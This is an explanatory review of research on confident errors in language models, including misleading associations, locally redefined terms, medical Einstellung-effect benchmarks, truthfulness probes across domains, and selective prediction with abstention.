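When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the ACM (0.0785) as with the American Academy (0.0099). Adve's name also overlaps slightly more with the ACM (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the error may come partly from what the model has learned about her and not only from her profession.

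The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by overlap. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Both this rating and the agreement among the ten answers rose with overlap. The researchers could also run the detectors from the surname experiment on the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. The detectors got steadily worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group.

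The detectors' decline is more informative than the rise in confidence. Many true answers also have high overlap (Paris and France appear together in many articles), so higher confidence may be justified when overlap is high. That explains the detectors' decline less easily, because they had to separate right from wrong answers within each group. For GPT-5, the evidence is limited to confidence and agreement, because its provider doesn't expose the internals that most of the detectors need.

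Overlap is only a rough proxy for ρ. It can't distinguish a misleading association from a true one, and Wikipedia is only a sample of what these models have read. *J* also treats the cue and the answer equally, while ρ is the chance of a particular answer given the cue. Suppose an obscure researcher appears in 10 articles, all of which mention the ACM, and the ACM appears in 5,000. The overlap is only 10/5,000, or 0.002, even though the researcher never appears without the ACM. And because the data on overlap are observational, the groups may also differ in other ways, such as how common the answers are or the type of question.

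### Confident errors about facts a model has stored

In the surname experiment, the model has no fact to recall about an unseen person, so it relies on the association. Strong associations can also override facts the model knows. To test this, Hu and colleagues took their questions about pairs of similar scientists and asked recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models about the two deciding facts separately. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, between 36% and 80% of errors were on questions where it had got both facts right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, mainly because it knew both facts for about 97% of the questions. It chose the wrong scientist only about 3% of the time.

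Hu and colleagues think the misleading association behind these errors links a person to a particular award, institution or field. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model was wrong less often on the 61% of questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting got 8% of those questions wrong, against 14% of the rest. The errors were hard to detect in Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy and two similar measures had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58, and three detectors that used the model's activations reached 0.57 to 0.66.

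In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors about known facts without building in a misleading association. They put each question six times to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after three worked examples, and counted the answer as known if all six replies matched it exactly. They then asked the known questions again with a different, mostly harmless introduction and only one worked example.

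The new introduction changed some answers. Gemma-2-9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but after an instruction to "offer information that is fully correct and factual", it answered "pentagon". With introductions meant to resemble ordinary use, the models got 4–5% of known trivia questions wrong and 7–11% of known questions from Natural Questions, another factual question set. Some of these errors may come from the missing worked examples rather than the new wording.

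The researchers then checked how many of these errors were confident. They measured confidence by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Across models, measures and question sets, 9–43% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. The table gives the figures for two versions of Mistral-7B, the second further trained to follow instructions.

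| Confidence measure | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, Natural Questions | Mistral-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-Instruct, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

These are shares of the errors on known questions, not of all errors or all answers. Mistral got about 5% of known trivia questions wrong, and 17.6% of those errors were confident by token probability, or roughly 1% of the known trivia questions. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives a little under 4%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found a similar range of 10–40% with more contrived introductions, including one in the voice of a child with a school project.

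Any imperfect signal puts some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so the percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a special type. Their consistency is better evidence. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 26–41% when confidence was measured by token probability, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. A model that was confidently wrong on a question under one introduction was therefore more likely than chance to be confidently wrong on it under the other.

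Grading could account for some of these confident errors. A model that knows an answer may confidently give an acceptable variant of it, which exact matching would mark wrong. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 errors by hand and found only one such case, but they sampled from all errors, and variants could be more common among the confident ones.

Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the smaller Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so. Methods that used the model's confidence to decide when to withhold an answer did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did even worse, while the performance of a probe on the model's activations dropped least.

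Rewording the question can correct these errors, because Simhi and colleagues chose questions that the model could answer under at least one wording. It couldn't help in the surname experiment, where the model had never read about the person whose birthplace it was asked for. The "pentagon" for "pentahedron" error seems to come from a strong association, but the researchers didn't test what caused the errors.

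Rewording can help to tell the two situations apart. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a *confabulation*. (Farquhar and colleagues use that word for something close to the opposite, an error that changes from one sample to the next.)

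A lucky guess can affect this test too, because a single correct answer counts as proof that the model has the knowledge. On questions that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions, the typical success rate over 30 wordings was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, about what a model would get by guessing among six plausible answers. Simhi and colleagues require six correct answers out of six, which is much stricter.

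When the models had no explicit permission to say "I don't know", 36% of their errors were confabulations. An instruction allowing it reduced this to 4%, because the models expressed doubt about most of the rest in at least one version of the question. The remaining errors were the ones the models asserted every time. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, but the detectors varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Signals from the models' activations caught confabulations better than signals from their wording, which gives a reader no sign that such an answer is wrong.

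## Familiar wording that calls for an unfamiliar answer

The surname ending -kov can predict a Russian birthplace well in one group of people and badly in another. Ordinary words can mislead in the same way when a document gives them a meaning that applies only there. A model that sees one passage but not the definition will often use the everyday meaning, and its answer can be wrong even when it agrees with everything the model has read.

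Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* with questions about contracts, online communities, a cryptocurrency exchange and two invented workplaces. Doctors face a related problem when a patient looks like a textbook case except for one detail that rules out the textbook answer. Several medical tests of language models have measured how often the models miss such details.

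### A contract with its own meaning for "Trademarks"

One of Wu and Xiao's examples comes from a real distribution agreement. The agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in its Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question is whether the distributor must report another company's confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when given only the reporting clause. When also given the definition, it gave the expected answer that the duty covers only the listed names.

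People who write contracts expect readers to know the definitions, so they don't repeat them in every clause. But a language model may never see the definitions, because systems that answer questions about long documents often show the model only a few passages found by a search. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

Contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, so the capital T would at least give a lawyer a hint that a definition was missing. The experiments don't show whether a model would ask for the definition for the same reason, because the models had to choose one of four answers.

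Wu and Xiao also tested whether models can use a definition when given one, using 1,244 human-written questions that each give a word a new meaning. GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning on 95% of them and GPT-6-astra on 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63%. For the two GPT models, then, the main difficulty is lacking the definition, not applying it.

### Redefined, invented and ordinary words

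For their most controlled experiment, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were common words with a new meaning, made-up words, or common words with their usual meaning. A model wrote multiple-choice questions about passages that used these terms.

The table shows how often two models were wrong without the definitions, on the same 456 questions. The last two columns give the AUROC of two confidence signals from DeepSeek V4 Flash, where 0.5 is chance.

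| Type of word | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6-astra | AUROC, sample agreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common word | 44.2% | 36.5% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Redefined words caused more errors than invented words, which no model had seen before, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem. Redefined words were worse because the model already has a meaning for them. As an invented example, suppose the trading desk uses "holiday" for a day when it trades only with existing clients. Asked whether an existing client can trade on a holiday, a model that knows only the ordinary meaning will say no, and the question may give it no reason to hesitate. If the desk called such days "florps", the model would have no usual meaning to fall back on and would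 have to look for clues in the passage.

The three groups contain different questions, so some of the gap could come from the questions themselves. But both models did worst on redefined words and best on ordinary words, as this explanation predicts.

GPT-6-astra, the stronger model, made 71% fewer errors than DeepSeek on ordinary words and 50% fewer on invented ones, but only 17% fewer on redefined words. Redefined words therefore accounted for 69% of its errors, compared with 53% of DeepSeek's. Greater knowledge and skill evidently don't help much when the fact a model needs exists only in one document.

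DeepSeek's confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers about redefined words. Sample agreement, the share of repeated answers that match, had an AUROC of 0.56. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, so DeepSeek tended to state slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, though the difference from chance is within the margin of error. Both signals did better on invented words, perhaps because the model can sometimes detect when a passage gives too little information to work out what a strange word means.

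A second model's uncertainty was no more useful. Wu and Xiao used Qwen2.5-7B's uncertainty about each question to predict DeepSeek's errors. The AUROC was 0.81 for ordinary words but only 0.54 for redefined ones. Both models had learned the same everyday meanings, so there was no reason to expect Qwen to be more uncertain than DeepSeek about redefined words.

### Errors that repeat across samples and models

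DeepSeek V4 Flash answered a larger set of 761 workplace questions once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then ten more times with random sampling. The greedy answer was wrong on 229 questions, and on 93 of these (41%) all ten samples gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote among the ten samples corrected 57% of the errors on ordinary words but only 35% of those on redefined words.

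On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples gave the correct answer. This should almost never happen if the greedy and sampled runs differed only in how the model picked a letter. When a wrong letter is the most probable, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the chance of ten correct samples is at most 1 in 1,024. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the wording of the prompt or how much the model wrote before choosing.

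Wu and Xiao describe their signal as disagreement among the ten samples. The samples all agreed on those 61 questions, so the signal would have counted the wrong greedy answers as confident. A developer who compared the greedy answer with the majority of the ten would have found a mismatch on at least 87 of the 229 errors, though the paper doesn't report how many correct answers this check would also flag. Repeated sampling may be more useful than an AUROC of 0.56 suggests, but it can't catch the 93 errors that never changed.

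Different models also tended to get the same questions wrong. DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that GPT-6-astra made on the 456 workplace questions, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. A second model would therefore catch fewer mistakes than its accuracy suggests. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for other reasons, since the comparison combined all three types of word.

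### What the definition adds

When given the source's definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved its accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. Wu and Xiao also had the model write its own explanation of each term, telling it the type of workplace but not the source. With that explanation added to the question, accuracy was 71%. The model's explanations fixed 86 errors but introduced 79, while the source's definitions fixed 209 and introduced only six. Asking a model to think about what a word means doesn't help much if it hasn't learned that meaning.

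Part of the gain could come from matching words, since the right option often shared words with the definition. On 180 questions where a simple test for shared words found no such clue, the source's definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, and the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Giving GPT-5.6-terra the contract's definitions raised its accuracy on 1,500 questions only from 79% to 84%. The definitions corrected 163 errors, left 157 in place and turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. One reason for the small gain is that a definition may refer to another part of the contract, as "Trademarks" refers to Exhibit A, and in at least one case the exhibit had been redacted. Some of the questions were also faulty. On a separate set of 671 questions tied more closely to the definitions, the original contract wording raised accuracy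 from 77% to 98%.

Confidence became more useful once the definition was available. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. On the workplace questions, its AUROC was 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with short definitions based on the source. On a set of contract questions, it rose from 0.64 to 0.87. The definitions also removed most of Jev's errors, so the two figures for each set describe different mistakes, and the remaining errors may have been easier to detect. Even so, a confidence signal can work reasonably well on the information a model has and still fail to show that something is missing.

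Wu and Xiao wrote the questions to test the limits of definitions, so these error rates are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Adding definitions made almost no difference on two public tests about contracts. It changed the score for finding relevant clauses by at most 0.3 points on one, and raised accuracy in judging whether a contract supports a given statement by at most 1.1 points on the other. Finding a clause about trademarks, for example, doesn't usually require knowing exactly which names it covers.

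### Answer keys written by a model

A model wrote most of the questions and their answer keys, so some answers recorded as errors may be correct. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each source. Both models agreed with the key on 18 of the workplace questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the cryptocurrency exchange questions and 3 of the online community questions. Wu and Xiao therefore treat the last two sets as exploratory.

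One of the two researchers then answered 27 of the 80 questions without seeing the keys and later checked the keys against the sources. Ten keys were correct, three were borderline, and 14 questions were invalid or had too little support in the source. One of these 14 offered only the letters A, B, C and D as its options. Another treated an action as mandatory when the contract only allowed it. The sample deliberately included many questions on which the checking models had disagreed, so probably fewer than half of all the questions are this bad.

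Wu and Xiao removed the 14 bad questions and found that their results barely changed. That is weak reassurance, because removing so few questions out of several thousand could hardly have changed much. Nobody has checked most of the remaining answer keys.

Wrong answer keys would distort the results that matter here, because they make a model that is confidently right look confidently wrong and make several good models appear to share an error. Even the trademark example is debatable, since using a confusingly similar name can infringe a trademark on the list. The workplace questions are the safest evidence because their keys passed the check most often and the researchers had fixed the meaning of every term before the model wrote any text.

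### The Einstellung effect in medicine

People also stick with a familiar method when a problem calls for another one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*. In a study published in 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jars. Those who had solved several with one complicated method often kept using it on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution.

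In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) introduce mARC-QA, a medical test built around this effect. It has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question invites a familiar response that the details of the case make wrong.

One question describes a lethargic patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. Medical texts often describe blood thinners causing brain bleeds, so the symptoms suggest one, but it is impossible in this patient. The right choice is to find out more, such as whether the lethargy is new. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible and cited an abnormal recording of the patient's brain activity, though a person without a brain couldn't have a normal one.

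Other questions were less bizarre. In one, a patient seemed to be unconscious, and GPT-4o missed the obvious first step of trying to wake them. In another, about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual advice to measure again and invented a special cuff for the forehead. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake.

The researchers made the familiar response wrong in three main ways. Some questions included a fact that ruled it out, as in the case of the missing brain. Others placed a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and described circumstances in which that threshold didn't apply. And 53 questions offered the option of seeking more information, which was sometimes better than acting without it. At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate, so the answers shouldn't depend on specialist knowledge.

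Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models of late 2024 and early 2025 scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Some models scored below 20%, about what guessing would give. The prompts asked the models to reason step by step, so these weren't fast answers, but writing out the reasoning evidently didn't stop the models from following the familiar pattern.

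The exam format alone can't explain the low scores. On MedQA, a set of more conventional questions from medical licensing exams, o1 scored 96.5% and still ranked first on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026.

### How sure the models were

Kim and colleagues estimated each model's confidence from how often its answers to the same question agreed. They asked every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which makes no medical difference. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, and the smaller ones were worse.

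The researchers also found much worse Brier scores on mARC-QA than on ordinary clinical questions. A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so some of the difference only reflects how hard the new questions were. The result shows poor calibration, but the researchers don't report how well agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones, so we can't tell whether a higher threshold could have filtered out the errors.

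They looked more closely at 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently correct" on nine of these and "confidently incorrect" on eight, with three undecided. The researchers called a model confidently incorrect if it was right in at most four of 15 runs, but it could have given several different wrong answers in the rest, which would suggest uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues argue that these decisive results count against faults in the questions, since both people and models should waver if a question is ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. This makes sense for ambiguous questions, but if a clear question has the wrong answer key, a good model would consistently choose the right answer and be marked wrong. The researchers also read the eight questions themselves and found no systematic faults, which is better evidence.

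mARC-QA is also a small test with an unusual purpose. Its authors wrote the questions to trip models up and say that such cases are unlikely in practice. They also acknowledge that expert review doesn't prove the Einstellung effect caused the errors. To test for that, they would need a matching version of each question in which the familiar response was right.

### Later medical tests

Results from newer models are harder to compare. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a large collection of medical tests. The models averaged 37% on mARC-QA, far below their 78% average on MedQA. Many of the models were small, so these averages don't show how well the best ones did.

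When Grok 4 answered the mARC-QA questions several times with the options in the same order, its best and worst scores differed by only two points. When the researchers shuffled the options, the difference grew to 11 points. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grew from two or three points to five. A developer who repeats the same prompt may therefore see stable results that depend partly on the order of the options.

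*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the matching cases that mARC-QA lacks. Each pair is based on a simulated patient whose two most likely diagnoses were almost equally probable. In the control version, certain details point to the first disease. For the "trap" version, a language model replaced those details with ones that point to the second disease and left the rest of the story unchanged. The test has 5,383 pairs, covering 49 diseases. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of them and judged 96% to be sound.

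The table shows how three models responded to the trap version after getting the control version right. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Control cases right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the correct one | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

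Keeping the old diagnosis was the most common response for all three. This is more direct evidence of the Einstellung effect than a low score on trick questions, because only the deciding details had changed. It isn't conclusive, though, because the models got only about half of the control cases right, and many of those correct diagnoses may have been lucky guesses. A model that happened to favour the first disease would be right on the control and wrong on the trap even if the familiar wording hadn't misled it.

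Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more prone to the effect because they have learned stronger associations. Their measure can't establish this because it counts how often a model gives the same diagnosis twice, so a weak model that answers erratically can look resistant. For example, Lingshu-7B kept its old diagnosis in only 37% of traps, but it got 15% of the control cases right.

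The researchers examined how the models went wrong but didn't measure confidence. GPT-5 overlooked the deciding evidence in more than 35% of its errors. In many of the others, it acknowledged the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also helped to check the test, along with DeepSeek-R1. The three models judged whether each trap case really pointed to the second disease, and a case needed approval from at least two of them. So for every pair, at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini had accepted the new diagnosis when it was suggested. It seems to be easier for these models to recognise that evidence fits a named disease than to change their own diagnosis in response to the same evidence.

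## Whether a confidence signal carries over to a new domain

Developers usually fit a confidence signal on questions with known answers and rely on it for questions whose answers nobody has checked. If the new questions come from a different domain, the signal may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. It may also keep its ranking while a score that used to go with 90% accuracy now goes with 50%. Most tests of the ranking have used probes, which predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right.

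### Probes tested on other tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions. In most other pairings, particularly those involving biology or school mathematics, the probe did much worse than one trained on the set being tested.

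The researchers then compared the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs, which the researchers call nearly orthogonal. That description is too strong, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of this model's activations would rarely have a similarity above 0.05. A value of 0.4 would still suggest some overlap.

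Varied training data didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the seven sets did substantially worse on the remaining one than a probe trained on that set, and a more elaborate detector of 16 small networks did no better. But a single probe trained on all seven sets came close to the specialised probes on each of them. One set of weights can therefore work for very different tasks if it is trained on examples of each.

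In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging pattern with a simpler probe. They took a model's activations at the last token of each trivia question, before it answered, and averaged them separately for the questions it then got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages was a direction, and they scored each new question by its position along it. The table shows how well the trivia direction ranked answers in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

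| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics in words | 0.50–0.60 |

The paper concludes that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, but its results for simple arithmetic don't fit that explanation. The number of steps may matter more. "What is 5 plus 2?" takes one step, while a GSM8K problem takes several, and the probe reads the activations before the model starts any of these steps. Still, directions trained on GSM8K itself ranked its answers fairly well, so the activations held some signal about these problems that the trivia direction missed.

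Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. It beat the trivia direction on new trivia questions in five of the six models, but the trivia direction did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on the three other factual sets. The classifier had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, which was of little use on the other sets. The direction seems to capture something about what the model itself knows, at least for facts.

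### Changing one thing at a time

When a probe fails to transfer from one question set to another, it is hard to tell why, because the sets can differ in subject, style, difficulty and how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these differences in medicine.

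Researchers started with 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had a language model rewrite each one as a textbook passage, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. Each version came with either the right answer or a wrong one, and four small models judged whether the answer was correct. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same format.

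Changing the style lowered the probes' score by 0.095 on average, and moving to medical specialties that weren't in the training data lowered it by only 0.031. Moving to other medical exams lowered it more, by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

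The comparison between style and exam is a little uneven. For each style, the researchers reported the result from the layer that worked best on the test questions themselves, which makes the result look better. Under different rules for choosing the layer, the average drop for style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, so it could be larger than the drop for MMLU.

Format didn't explain the failure on MedMCQA. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the American exam, the AUROC was 0.559, against 0.561 for the originals. They suspect that MedMCQA's wrong options are unusually tempting, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it.

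The best cutoff was much less stable than the ranking. For one model, the score that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. A developer who set the cutoff using textbook questions could have rejected or accepted nearly every answer in another style, even though the probe still ranked the answers usefully.

### True statements in unusual wording

When a probe fails on a new domain, it may have learned the wrong thing, or the model may no longer clearly represent the difference between right and wrong. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on the altered text instead of reusing old ones. If a new probe also does badly, poor transfer can't explain its failure.

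Their probes had to classify statements, such as simple claims about cities and animals, as true or false. The researchers altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words the way Yoda does in *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual the resulting text was by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict.

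On the original version of the simplest set, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose across four datasets and ten models, though at very different rates. Larger models weren't reliably better. The probe's AUROC fell much faster for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the smaller ones. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so a correct answer to the original is weak evidence of how the model handles a different wording.

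Negation was an exception. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but the new probes separated true from false negated statements just as well as they separated the originals. The information was already there, but the old probes hadn't located it. Translation had the opposite effect, barely raising perplexity but making true and false statements much harder to separate.

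Some of these alterations are unlike anything a user would type, and heavy misspelling may remove some of a statement's meaning. Mishra and colleagues found a milder effect with more natural changes. Their clinical notes and casual messages had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam questions, but the probes kept most of their ability to rank answers.

### The same sum inside a word problem

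Arithmetic is one of the clearer cases of successful transfer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as "327+471=" and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct first digit. Both probes were right more than 90% of the time, including when the model's own answer was wrong.

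A disagreement between the two predictions suggests that the model is about to make a mistake, so comparing them can detect errors. Most versions of this detector told right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

The second probe might have learned to add the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because, at an early layer, probes could read both numbers almost perfectly but could not yet predict the sum. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small probe trained on a few hundred examples might fail to learn addition even with both numbers available.

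The researchers then applied detectors trained on bare sums to word problems from GSM8K that required only addition. The model wrote each step of its working as an equation, and the detectors distinguished right steps from wrong ones with about 85% accuracy. Detectors trained on the word problems did hardly any better.

This is consistent with the failure of the trivia direction on GSM8K. Sun's detectors read the activations just before each sum, in a fixed format, when the model faced the same kind of calculation as in training, although the surrounding story had changed. The result suggests that a signal can carry over to a new setting when the model does the same computation there, but it doesn't show that the signal works on mathematics in general.

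Telling the model that a step was wrong didn't help much. When the researchers flagged 178 wrong steps and asked it to redo them, it corrected about 21 at best.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general signal

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that these failures to transfer don't rule out a general signal, because a probe trained on one domain can learn a signal specific to that domain even if a general one exists.

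A probe can fail in a new domain even when the model's activations contain a signal that works there. Suppose one feature, G, rises by 1 whenever an answer is right, in any domain. Another feature, T, rises by 3 when a trivia answer is right, but in mathematics it depends only on the length of the problem. A difference-of-averages probe trained on trivia gives T three times as much weight as G. On mathematics, the probe mostly measures length, so its ranking of answers falls towards chance even though G still tracks correctness. A probe trained on both domains could learn to rely on G.

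The angle between two probes can mislead for a related reason. Take two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension, and they rank answers in nearly the same order. Ying and colleagues allow for this by including the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

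cos_Σ(**a**, **b**) = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** · **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

In the example, the ordinary cosine is 0 and this version is 99/101, or 0.98. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In their experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close link is expected because one of the probes was trained on the test domain and was nearly perfect there. The measure also needs graded examples from the new domain, so a developer can use it to explain transfer after the fact but not to predict whether a probe will work.

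The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

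Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. They isolated some of each. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, probes still found directions that worked in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

The joint probe's training data included every domain on which the researchers tested it, which weakens it as evidence for a general signal. The probe may be a combination of specialised detectors that don't interfere with each other. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, as we would expect if the joint probe were such a combination. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility themselves. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's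 activations along the general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring right answers over wrong ones, while most of the specialised directions made it slightly better.

A domain left out of training is a better test, and the results there conflict. Azizian's probes, trained on six tasks, failed this test. Six may have been too few, since Ying and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which training on more than 40 datasets produced robust transfer to new tasks.

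Even a general truth direction might not catch a model's mistakes. Ying's experiments mostly used statements about facts a large model has probably learned. When a model makes a mistake, it may represent its false answer as true, just as associated hallucinations resemble correct answers inside the model.

### Coverage and selective risk

AUROC describes a ranking, but a working system has to decide which answers to show. In *selective prediction*, it shows an answer only if the confidence signal passes a cutoff and abstains otherwise. If there are *N* questions and the system shows *C* right answers and *E* wrong ones, then

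coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions with these confidences:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 40% | 30% |
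| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Showing every answer gives 100% coverage and 40% selective risk. With a cutoff of 65%, the system shows six answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is 17%. With a cutoff of 82%, it shows four answers, all correct. The right balance depends on how harmful an error is. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for abstaining, the system should answer when its chance of error is below *c*. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces this rule to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1957.

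Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang applied this framework to changes of domain in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They found that a question-answering model's own probabilities were unreliable outside the domain it was trained on, so they trained a second model, a *calibrator*, to predict its errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calibrator worked better when its training data included some examples from outside that domain.

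Terven and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-14B, but trained only on trivia. One copy of the model answered questions, and a second copy was trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. The baseline was the original model's P(True), its own estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, adjusted on separate trivia questions. At required accuracies of 65% and 85%, the trained judge raised average coverage on new trivia questions from the baseline's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

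They then used the same judge and the same adjustment on Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions. Their score for a required accuracy τ is

score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

which is zero for a system that never answers and negative when the answers it shows are less accurate than required. The trained judge did better than the baseline on Natural Questions, but its average score was still negative. A system that said "I don't know" to everything would have beaten it. Exact-match grading may account for some of this.

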